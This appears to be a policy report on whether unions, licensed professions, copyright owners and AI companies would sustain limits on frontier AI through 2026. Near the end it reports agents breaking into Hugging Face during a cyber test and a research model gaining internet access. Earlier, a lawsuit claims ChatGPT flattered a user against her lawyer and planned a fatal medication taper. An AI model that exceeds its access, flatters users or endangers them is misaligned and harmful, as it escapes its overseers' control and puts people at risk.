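| Firemen on diesel locomotives | 1937–1972 | Union members | Union contracts; some state laws | Arbitration; gradual job cuts |
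| West Coast longshoremen's work rules | 1930s–1960 | Union members | The union | A buyout |
| New York printers' limits on automation | Until 1974 | Union members | The union | Lifetime job guarantees |
| Limits on CFCs | 1987–present | The public; makers of substitutes | Governments, with trade penalties | No major threat so far |
| US moratorium on nuclear tests | 1992–present | The US government, which keeps its lead | Congress, then presidents | Suspected foreign tests; Trump's 2025 order |
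| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970–present | Nuclear powers; countries with unarmed neighbors | Inspectors and the superpowers | Rivalry among the enforcers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997–present | The public; chemical exporters | Inspectors and member governments | Governments that break the rules |
| German nuclear phaseout | 2002–present, weakened 2010–11 | Opponents of nuclear power; renewable energy producers | Federal and state governments | Energy prices; regret among voters and leaders |
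| European limits on GM crops | Late 1990s–present, looser from 2026 | Organic farmers; non-GMO brands | EU and national governments | Gene editing |
| Bans on human cloning | Late 1990s–present | People with moral objections | National governments | Little so far, since few want it |
| US barrier to heritable genome editing | 2015–present | People with moral objections; other gene therapy companies | The FDA, under a yearly rider | Start-ups; countries with looser rules |
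| US ban on overland supersonic flight | 1973–2025 | People under flight paths | The FAA | A company with a quieter plane |

Campaigners started several of these restraints, but governments and unions did nearly all the enforcing. The restraints also tended to last when the businesses they hurt had another way to make money. DuPont sold substitutes for CFCs, Germany's electricity companies had other power plants, and makers of GM seeds could sell them in the Americas. The restraint on supersonic flight hurt hardly anyone for decades. Restraints weakened when a new method made the rule obsolete, when an important supporter changed sides, or when a company appeared that wanted the forbidden product.

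A lasting limit on frontier AI would have to keep a rich industry from making or selling its main product anywhere for decades, while demand was growing and no substitute was available. None of these restraints did that. European rules on genetically modified crops come closest, but they covered only one continent, and farmers in the United States alone planted more than 70 million hectares of these crops.

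## Do workers and unions have a lasting interest in limiting frontier AI?

Unions have resources that campaigns against a technology usually lack, including dues, permanent staff, and members who notice when an employer breaks a rule. Many of their members also have reason to fear for their jobs. Yet by December 2026, American unions had used these resources almost entirely to control how employers use AI and to get workers a share of the money from it. Hardly any had asked for a limit on building stronger models.

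### What unions have asked for

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published eight principles on AI in October 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for bargaining over new technology, human review of automated decisions about pay and firing, and income support and retraining for people who lose their jobs. It also calls for developers to get creative workers' consent and pay them before training AI on their work. At the federation's convention in June 2026, delegates added demands for a stronger safety net and a share of the economic gains.

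The convention's statement, *Resolution 7* (2026), goes further in one phrase, which would have working people decide "how and whether" AI is developed. But its program includes no cap on training and no pause, and another part demands that union labor build and run the country's data centers.

AFSCME, which represents state and local government employees, came closer to supporting limits in August 2026. Its convention approved *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution saying that the union and its affiliates "should consider supporting" state and local moratoriums on data center construction. The resolution cites water, electricity, noise and tax subsidies. The moratoriums would last only long enough to study the effects and revise the rules. A quiet data center that covered its own costs would meet most of these objections. A companion resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026),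 calls for mandatory bargaining over AI and a tax on the industry to pay for retraining.

Nurses' unions have concentrated on AI in hospitals. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, wants employers to prove that an AI system is safe for patients before using it.

The clearest exception is Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union. In September 2026 he argued that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible.

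### What they have won

The strongest restriction covers ports on the East and Gulf Coasts, where the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped container traffic for three days in October 2024. The resulting *Master Contract* with USMX, the employers' group, runs until September 30, 2030. It prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction." An employer who wants other new technology must first negotiate staffing with the local union. If they can't agree within 120 days, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to arbitration.

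The union can demand an outside audit. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the workers may stop work. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that the contract also bars AI from clerical work.

These rules slow automation but do not stop it. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes cranes in New Jersey that move by themselves for part of their path, so one worker can handle several by video. The ILA won one added job for each of these cranes, but that still leaves fewer jobs than ordinary cranes would need. Nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the deal, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

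Screen actors won a weaker limit in 2026. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, was worried about "synthetics," AI-generated performers that do not resemble any identifiable person. The studios agreed that they do not intend to give a synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value." According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio must notify the union and bargain before using one, and the union can seek damages from an arbitrator.

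Neither the union nor the studios defined "significant additional value," according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The studios had rejected paying a fund whatever a human actor would have earned. The union's chief negotiator expects about a month of bargaining and arbitration to deter producers.

The Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract keeps its 2023 rules, which prevent studios from requiring writers to use AI. The union's summary lists one new protection, which requires companies that license scripts to train commercial AI to tell the union and, if asked, discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The actors' union has a similar clause. Neither union can veto a license, and if the talks lead to regular payments, their members will earn money from AI training.

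The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed a California bill to require a human in self-driving heavy trucks for five years. Legislators passed it in 2023 by votes of 36 to 2 and 69 to 4, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Transport Topics, *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*). He vetoed another Teamsters-backed bill the next year (Lockridge, 2024). Two-thirds of each house could have overridden him, and the 2023 bill had passed with far more support than that. No override followed, so it seems the legislators who voted for the union's bill were unwilling to fight their governor over it.

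| Demand | Who made it | Type | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fully automated ports | Dockworkers | Use limit | In force until September 2030 |
| Added jobs for semi-automated cranes | Dockworkers | Share of the gains | In force until September 2030 |
| Limits on synthetic performers | Screen actors | Use limit | In force until June 2030 |
| Talks on payment for AI training | Actors and writers | Share of the gains | In force until mid-2030 |
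| A human in self-driving trucks | Teamsters | Use limit | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |
| Proof of safety before hospitals use AI | Nurses | Use limit | Still a demand |
| Human review of automated decisions | AFL-CIO | Use limit | Still a demand |
| Tax on the AI industry for retraining | AFSCME | Share of the gains | Still a demand |
| Temporary moratoriums on data centers | AFSCME | Limit on development, for local reasons | Affiliates may decide |
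| Opposition to data centers because of AI | President of the office workers' union | Limit on development | Still a demand |

The writers', actors' and dockworkers' contracts all expire between May and September 2030. Each union will then have to win its protections again from employers who can choose among much more capable machines.

### Who is losing work?

Employers have already cited AI in laying off tens of thousands of workers, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Their explanations are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because a company can blame AI for job cuts it wanted to make for other reasons.

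*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, estimates from American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the overall mix of American jobs was not changing unusually fast. Both studies predate the strongest AI agents of late 2026, so the effect may now be larger.

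If employers mostly cut jobs by hiring fewer beginners, the people who lose out will often not yet belong to a union. New York's printers similarly gave up the jobs of future printers.

Many of the exposed jobs are also in offices where few workers belong to unions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 5.9 percent of private-sector workers were union members in 2024, and fewer than 2 percent were in finance or in professional and technical services, which include much of the country's programming, accounting and legal work. But about 32 percent of government workers were union members, which helps explain why AFSCME has taken such an interest in AI.

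### Why construction unions want data centers

The AI boom has meant steady work for the people who build data centers. Spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier. A local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices, who are spending years learning a trade that a moratorium could leave with much less work. This training is a sunk investment of the kind Coate and Morris describe, but it puts the apprentices' interests on the side of the AI companies.

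The companies have worked to keep this support. In March 2026 a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI, and in April it announced a labor agreement for an OpenAI and Oracle campus in Michigan. In September the IBEW and unions of plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators joined OpenAI and the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank in a campaign, starting in seven states, to prevent moratoriums. The IBEW's president told Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, that "blanket bans" would "threaten good middle-class jobs."

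Construction unions are also useful allies in local politics because they can bring many members to public meetings. Fortune (2026) reported that members sat in the front row of a city council meeting in Joliet, Illinois, with signs that read "vote yes for union jobs." A Pennsylvania state senator told the magazine that fellow Democrats were reluctant to support her bill to regulate data centers because it competed with a weaker one that unions backed. On Long Island, the head of a building trades council wrote against New York's one-year moratorium (Aracich, 2026, *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*).

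Other labor leaders have mostly avoided a fight with them. At the AFL-CIO convention, the president of its Massachusetts federation criticized California's governor for ordering more research on AI when workers needed action. But she and others made clear they did not support Senator Sanders's data center moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers, appeared at an event where Sanders presented the bill, but her union does not support a national moratorium either. The union runs a teacher training program with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

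In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the organizer Stephen Lerner urged unions to choose a side. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, described ordinary members resisting leaders who embrace AI. For now, the AFL-CIO's program avoids the disagreement, because electricians lose nothing when a call center has to bargain over chatbots.

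This division hurts supporters of restraint because the workers with the most direct power over frontier AI are the ones who wire and cool the data centers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that construction unions could use their position to demand job protection and a share of the profits. Those terms would make data centers more expensive, but the unions would still have a reason to want them built.

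Construction unions may not always support AI, since they need work, and building power lines or factories would also provide it. A government that wanted to restrain AI could offer them other projects, but at July's rate it would have to replace about $78 billion of construction spending a year.

### Would unions gain from a limit on development?

There is a good case that workers and unions have a lasting interest in limiting frontier AI. A union contract binds only the employers who sign it, so a film company outside the actors' agreement can fill its cast with synthetic performers and undercut the studios bound by it. A limit on frontier models would apply to every employer. It would also protect people, including plumbers and electricians, from abilities that no model has yet but that future ones may develop, such as controlling capable robots.

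But such a limit would do little about the AI that employers already have. If all training of stronger models stopped tomorrow, call centers could keep installing today's chatbots for years. The workers most worried now would therefore gain less from the limit than from rules on how their own employers use AI.

Olson's argument about large groups applies to unions too. Suppose a limit on frontier AI would protect 10 million jobs, and a union represents 25,000 of them. Its members would receive one four-hundredth of the limit's benefit, but all of the benefit of a clause in their own contract. The ILA has the money and discipline to defend a restraint for decades, but it has little reason to use them for a limit that would mostly benefit other workers.

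### Would job losses strengthen labor or weaken it?

Large job losses could make unions angrier and more popular. In May 2026 the AFL-CIO released data showing that workers favor limits on workplace AI by wide margins and trust unions more than either party on the subject (Ryan, 2026, *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*). The federation has an interest in that result, but unions have grown in hard times before. American union membership more than doubled between 1933 and 1939, while unemployment was still very high. If programmers and accountants organized in the same way, unions would gain a large group of members with a strong reason to oppose better models.

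However, the workers who joined unions in the 1930s had a new legal right to organize, and the factories still needed them. People whom AI replaces cannot strike, and they soon stop paying dues. Strikes by those who keep their jobs may also do less damage. The actors' new contract prohibits studios from using an actor's digital replica during a strike when the actor could have refused the work, so their union evidently takes this risk seriously.

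A shrinking industry can change a union's priorities, as it did for Hollywood's writers. Film and television companies had cut jobs, for several reasons besides AI, and the writers' health fund was running short of money. The fund became a key focus of the 2026 talks, which brought it at least $321 million in additional contributions, while the new AI clause provided only for notice and discussion. A union will understandably put health insurance first when its members are losing it.

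Union support for limits on AI depends heavily on how jobs are lost. Sudden layoffs among members of a strong union could produce a powerful campaign, at least for a few years. A slow decline in hiring leaves unions with fewer members each year and no obvious person to lead a protest. The early evidence on young workers looks more like the slow decline. Unions are therefore likely to help most with limits that come early, before most of the job losses that would persuade their members to support them.

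### Would a settlement end the opposition?

Employers or governments could grant most of what unions have asked for without slowing AI development. Union members may also want AI companies to do well because, as Mills Rodrigo notes, much of their financial future depends on the industry's success. A generous offer of pay, job guarantees and retraining would probably satisfy many members, as earlier buyouts satisfied the printers and the West Coast longshoremen.

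Some objections are harder to settle with money. A nurse who thinks an AI system endangers patients will still think so after a raise. But a hospital could meet that objection by keeping nurses in charge, and the nurse would then have no special reason to support limits on the size of new models.

Workers may also find a promise of compensation hard to believe. The printers could go to court to enforce their contract with two newspapers. If AI displaced millions of people, their settlement would probably be a government benefit, which a later Congress could cut after the recipients had lost their power to strike. Unions that foresee this might refuse to trade their present strength for future payments.

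The dockworkers' history suggests that even a successful settlement covers only one technology. In 1960 the ILA won a royalty of $1 a ton on containers that its members did not pack, and employers added similar payments in 1971 and 1977. Shippers still pay them. The union accepted containers, but the royalties helped keep it and its members prosperous enough to oppose later automation, and in early 2025 it came close to a second strike over automated cranes.

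AI companies release a stronger model every few months, so a settlement would have to cover jobs that nobody yet knows are at risk. AFSCME's proposed tax could adapt to this because it would raise more money as the industry grew. But it would also make retraining programs depend on the growth that limits on frontier AI are supposed to prevent.

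## Do licensed professions and copyright owners have such an interest?

The law forbids outsiders to do the work of doctors, lawyers and therapists, a protection that most union members lack. Copyright owners can sue for enormous sums when someone copies their work illegally. By late 2026 both groups had used these powers against AI companies with some success. They were mostly trying to control who may sell certain services or to get paid for training data, and neither group was campaigning for a limit on stronger models.

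### How a license works as a restraint

A license gives its holder the legal right to do certain work, which is usually an offense for anyone else to do. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6 percent of employed Americans, or about 35 million people, held a license in 2025. The share was 71.3 percent among health practitioners and 59.8 percent in legal occupations, but only 6.4 percent in computer and mathematical ones.

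Members of a profession do much of the work of enforcing its licensing rules. They often sit on the boards that investigate complaints, and they notice unlicensed rivals who take their customers. In North Carolina, a state board run mostly by dentists sent dozens of warning letters to people who offered cheap teeth whitening. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board controlled by practitioners must obey antitrust law unless state officials actively supervise it.

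### Unauthorized practice of law

American lawyers did not always have this protection. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) notes that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the right to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent because it wanted to protect clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders."

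By the late nineteenth century, lawyers were also losing business to companies that handled paperwork. In 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services, and in 1930 the American Bar Association formed a committee on unauthorized practice. In 1961 Arizona's supreme court ruled that real estate agents could not draw up routine sales contracts, but the agents took the question to the voters, who overruled the court the next year by more than three to one.

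Software makers have also found ways around the rules. In January 1999 a federal court banned Texas sales of *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people write wills and leases, after a committee made up mostly of lawyers sued. Within months the legislature exempted such software if it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fought North Carolina's bar for years. A 2015 settlement let it keep operating there but required it to have a local lawyer review its templates and to give customers a similar notice.

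Arizona and Utah loosened the rules further in 2020. Arizona let people who are not lawyers own law firms, and Utah let approved companies test new legal services, some provided without lawyers, under its supreme court's supervision.

The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI in Illinois for practicing law without a license, among other things. The suit concerns a woman who wanted to reopen a disability claim she had settled. Nippon says that ChatGPT agreed her lawyer had "gaslit" her, and that she then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people who represent themselves. The case was still pending in October 2026. If Nippon wins, OpenAI may have to restrict legal help in Illinois, but it could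 still train any model it liked.

### Laws that reserve therapy for people

Illinois passed a law against AI therapy in August 2025. The state's licensing department, IDFPR, developed it with legislators and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, and both chambers passed it unanimously, according to IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). The announcement justified the law as protecting both patients and the jobs of the state's therapists. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* gives consumer protection as its purpose. The therapists have both of the motives that Yandle divided between Baptists and bootleggers.

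Therapists may still use AI for administration, and for support during sessions if the client receives a written notice and agrees in writing. They may not let AI talk to clients as a therapist would, make treatment decisions, detect emotions or draft a treatment plan that no professional reviews, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). The Illinois law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials not presented as therapy. A general chatbot that people talk to about their troubles may therefore be legal if it is not presented as therapy.

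IDFPR can fine violators up to $10,000. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that the department relies on complaints from the public and that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois. The department does not appear to have announced any fines by late 2026, but Ash's withdrawal shows that a law can work without fines, at least against a company whose only product is therapy.

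*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as well as Illinois. A California bill would let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). The state's medical association had already backed a 2025 law, enforced by licensing boards, that prohibits chatbots from implying that they hold a health care license.

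Officials and families can also use older licensing laws. Pennsylvania sued over Character.AI chatbots that posed as psychiatrists (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) found chatbots on five websites that claimed, when prompted, to have a Pennsylvania medical license. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

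### Why professionals want better tools

Doctors are adopting AI quickly. In a survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81 percent used it in their practices in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. They most often use it to summarize research and write clinical notes. In the American Bar Association's survey, about 30 percent of lawyers used AI in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier, and the share is probably much higher now.

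AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that nearly half of doctors strongly oppose patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician. The American Medical Association's chief executive wants AI to "enhance—not replace—physicians," as quoted in the association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. In the association's survey, doctors ranked clear rules on liability highest among regulations that would build trust in AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026).

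These attitudes are consistent. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract that takes ten hours to write, and AI cuts the work to four hours. The lawyer's earnings rise from $100 to $250 an hour. But if clients could buy the same contract from a chatbot for $20, the lawyer might earn nothing. The lawyer gains from a better model as long as only lawyers may sell the result. Guild masters judged inventions in much the same way.

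This arrangement may not last. Competition between lawyers would eventually push down the price of legal work, and firms might hire fewer young lawyers. If chatbots became clearly safer than doctors, patients would start to ask why the law kept them from using a chatbot instead. Members of a profession who looked far enough ahead might want to stop models from getting that good. But they would have to give up a useful tool now to prevent a loss that may come after many of them have retired.

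### Copyright owners in court

Most copyright suits against AI companies depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Two of the best-known are the Authors Guild's suit against OpenAI and *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, both filed in late 2023. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, is hearing them together with about a dozen similar cases. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that he had not ruled on fair use as of mid-November 2026.

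*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights to 10.8 million works. At the usual legal minimum of $750 per work, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion in damages, though courts can count many articles as a single work and may reduce very large awards. In its original complaint, the *Times* also asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles. Such an order would be a real restraint, at least on existing models, but the threat of one is also useful in negotiating a price.

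The briefs from outside groups suggest that most copyright owners would accept payment for the use of their work in AI training. By the October deadline, 26 briefs supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The publishers' associations argued that licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable." Hendrix notes that the talent agency CAA and others also called training licenses workable in their brief. The actors' and writers' unions supported the plaintiffs, while the U.S. Justice Department has urged the court to find that training is fair use.

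Copyright owners have already won one appeal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used notes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, to train a search tool for lawyers. It was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

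That reasoning may not help much against OpenAI, since ROSS's tool did not generate text and was a closer competitor, as Jahner (2026) points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. Not all authors welcome the decision, either. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. Thomson Reuters itself does not object to AI for lawyers. In 2023, two years after ROSS closed, it paid $650 million for Casetext, which makes an AI legal assistant.

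### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

In July 2026 a judge approved Anthropic's settlement with authors who had sued it over pirated books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known U.S. copyright settlement. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and owners had claimed about 91 percent of them by then, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

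The settlement did not limit training. An earlier ruling in the case had allowed AI companies to train on books they bought legally, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains. At an assumed $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought every book on the list for about $10 million. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* notes that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Anthropic told the court it had not used these files to train any model it sold, so destroying them should not affect its products.

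Other judges may be stricter. In a 2025 case against Meta, a judge in the same district suggested that training could be illegal if AI-generated books flooded the market for human ones. Evidence for such flooding is contested. In October 2026 Judge Stein excluded a study that found AI books displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI argued that its author had failed to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies this.

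### Does payment turn an opponent into a partner?

Anthropic's payment settled only claims about copying done on or before August 25, 2025. Authors can still sue over later copying or over what Claude writes, so they remain potential opponents. A license creates a longer relationship between a copyright owner and an AI company. Universal Music sued the AI music company Udio in 2024, then settled in October 2025 and agreed to develop a licensed music service with it. The *Times* licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 while continuing to sue OpenAI. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

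A copyright owner who receives regular payments from an AI company has a stake in the company's growth. If each new model requires a new license, a halt on training would cost the owner money. Licensing can therefore create defenders of AI development in the way Coate and Morris describe, especially among companies that hire staff and reorganize their archives to supply data.

Payment does less to satisfy people whom AI replaces. A novelist who receives $3,000 once but loses $2,000 in sales every year is worse off within two years. An illustrator whose clients now generate their own pictures may get no payment at all. These people still have a reason to oppose stronger models, but they are scattered, and the publishers and record companies that could lead them have often already made deals.

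### How the two groups fare on the four tests

Licensed professions are very well organized. Many states require lawyers to join the state bar, which is a stronger inducement than the selective incentives Olson described for voluntary associations. A profession's licensing requirement also has no expiration date, while a union has to renegotiate its contract every few years. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that a compulsory bar may not spend objecting members' dues on political causes unrelated to regulating lawyers or improving legal services. A campaign for a training compute threshold would probably count as unrelated.

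The professions do poorly on the other tests. They gain more from a rule about who may sell advice than from a limit on development, and AI companies can keep them content by selling them good tools. Their legal power may survive even if AI outperforms them, much as Quebec's dairy industry kept its protection long after margarine became popular. In practice, their power is less secure, because regulators can't easily detect patients asking a chatbot for advice at home.

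Large copyright owners also have money, lawyers and trade associations. But many of them are asking for payment, so they are about the easiest opponents to buy off. Their bargaining power could shrink as AI companies learn to train on machine-generated data or move training to countries such as Japan, whose law permits more copying for AI training. News publishers have a better chance of keeping their bargaining power, because chatbots need fresh articles to answer questions about current events.

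### Could many use limits add up to a restraint?

Companies pay for frontier training with revenue and investors' money, so limits on the use of AI might slow training even if nobody intended that. The revenue effect looks small. If AI companies earned money from each occupation in proportion to its number of workers, and governments closed all licensed work to AI, the companies would lose 21.6 percent of their revenue. They would make up the loss in a little over four months if their remaining revenue doubled every year, or in about eleven months if it grew 30 percent a year.

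The real loss could be larger, since doctors and lawyers do more valuable work than the average employee, but it is more likely to be smaller, because the laws passed so far let professionals buy AI. Software development, one of the largest paid uses of AI, is almost entirely unlicensed, and only 8.9 percent of office and administrative workers hold a license.

A cut in revenue would also delay AI development less than it seems to. If better algorithms reduce the cost of a given capability threefold to sixfold each year, a company that permanently halved its training budget would reach each level of capability only about five to eight months later. The delay could be longer if the company also had less money for research on algorithms.

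Limits on how AI is used would have a bigger effect if they changed what investors expected. Investors are paying for models that could do a large share of office work, and they might stop if they thought governments would never allow it. But convincing them would take strict limits in most large economies, covering the work of accountants' assistants, programmers and call center workers as well as doctors. Most of those workers have no licensing board to write or enforce the rules.

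## Would AI companies defend limits on themselves?

AI companies could do more to defend limits on AI than any union or profession. They understand the technology, and they have money to lobby when the public is thinking about something else. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slower pace, but they wanted only a temporary slowdown, on conditions they would largely judge for themselves.

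### What the leading companies could gain

A large company can spread the cost of following a rule over more sales. Suppose safety tests and audits cost $50 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Such a rule protects the leading companies from newcomers even if legislators care only about safety. Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competition.

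A limit could also end an expensive race. The table gives one company's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, in an invented market with one equally strong rival.

| | Rival stops training stronger models | Rival keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 35 | 10 |
| Company keeps training | 50 | 20 |

Each company earns more by training, whatever its rival does, so both train and earn $20 billion a year. If an enforced limit made both stop, each would earn $35 billion a year, which is $15 billion more.

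That gain would shrink if others could catch up. Better algorithms keep making it cheaper to match a given model, so two companies that stopped advancing would soon face many sellers of equally good models. If this competition cut the leaders' profits from 35 to 10, they would be better off racing again. Leading companies therefore have a reason to want barriers to entry alongside any ceiling, and to turn against the ceiling if the barriers fail.

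Regulation can also reduce legal risk, because a company that follows an official standard can argue in court that it took reasonable care. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits over catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. *Bleeding the Future*, a page from the ChatGPT boycott campaign QuitGPT, accuses donors to the industry's largest super PAC of seeking immunity even for mass deaths.

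OpenAI says it does not want rules that keep competitors out. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, argued that safety requirements should apply only to the few frontier laboratories and exempt start-ups and most open models. Those exemptions would give OpenAI less protection from competitors, and so less reason to defend limits on frontier AI.

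### Why they keep training

Investors and the many employees who own shares are counting on growth from stronger models. If one company alone stopped developing them, it would also lose customers to rivals within months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave other reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. A verified agreement with China could answer the first argument but not the other two, so Anthropic might still oppose a long halt even if no rival could take advantage of it.

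Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Whether it would stop therefore depends largely on what evidence would change his mind. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation twice in about three years. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In September 2026 Lehane asked for mandatory national safety rules and announced support for several state bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He attributed the change to a recent jump in AI's capabilities.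 That may well be the reason, but the company could change its position again.

### What regulatory capture usually produces

Regulatory capture means bending a rule or regulator to serve the industry it governs. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that companies would get weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen said companies exerted influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research.

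These interviews show what experts believed in 2024, not how often companies succeeded. But they suggest that supporters of restraint should worry more about a captured regulator being too lenient with every company than about it being too strict with newcomers. Such a regulator might keep a legal ceiling but raise it whenever a leading company was ready to train a larger model.

In "Anti-Regulatory AI" (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that safety work can itself help companies avoid regulation. The tests and methods that companies develop for controlling their models draw regulators' attention toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. This can happen even if the methods work as advertised. A government that relies on a company's own tests to decide whether training may continue has given up much of its power to stop it.

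This criticism fits some of the companies' actions in 2026 better than others. Lehane wanted independent assessors and said voluntary standards should add to binding law, not replace it. But OpenAI based its decisions to stop and restart training that year on standards it had written itself.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause, which was to last two weeks, on August 18, 2026. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. There was also early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement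 learning, the stage in which a model improves by practicing tasks. OpenAI also moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

OpenAI's second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," its head of safety systems said in a statement (quoted in Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

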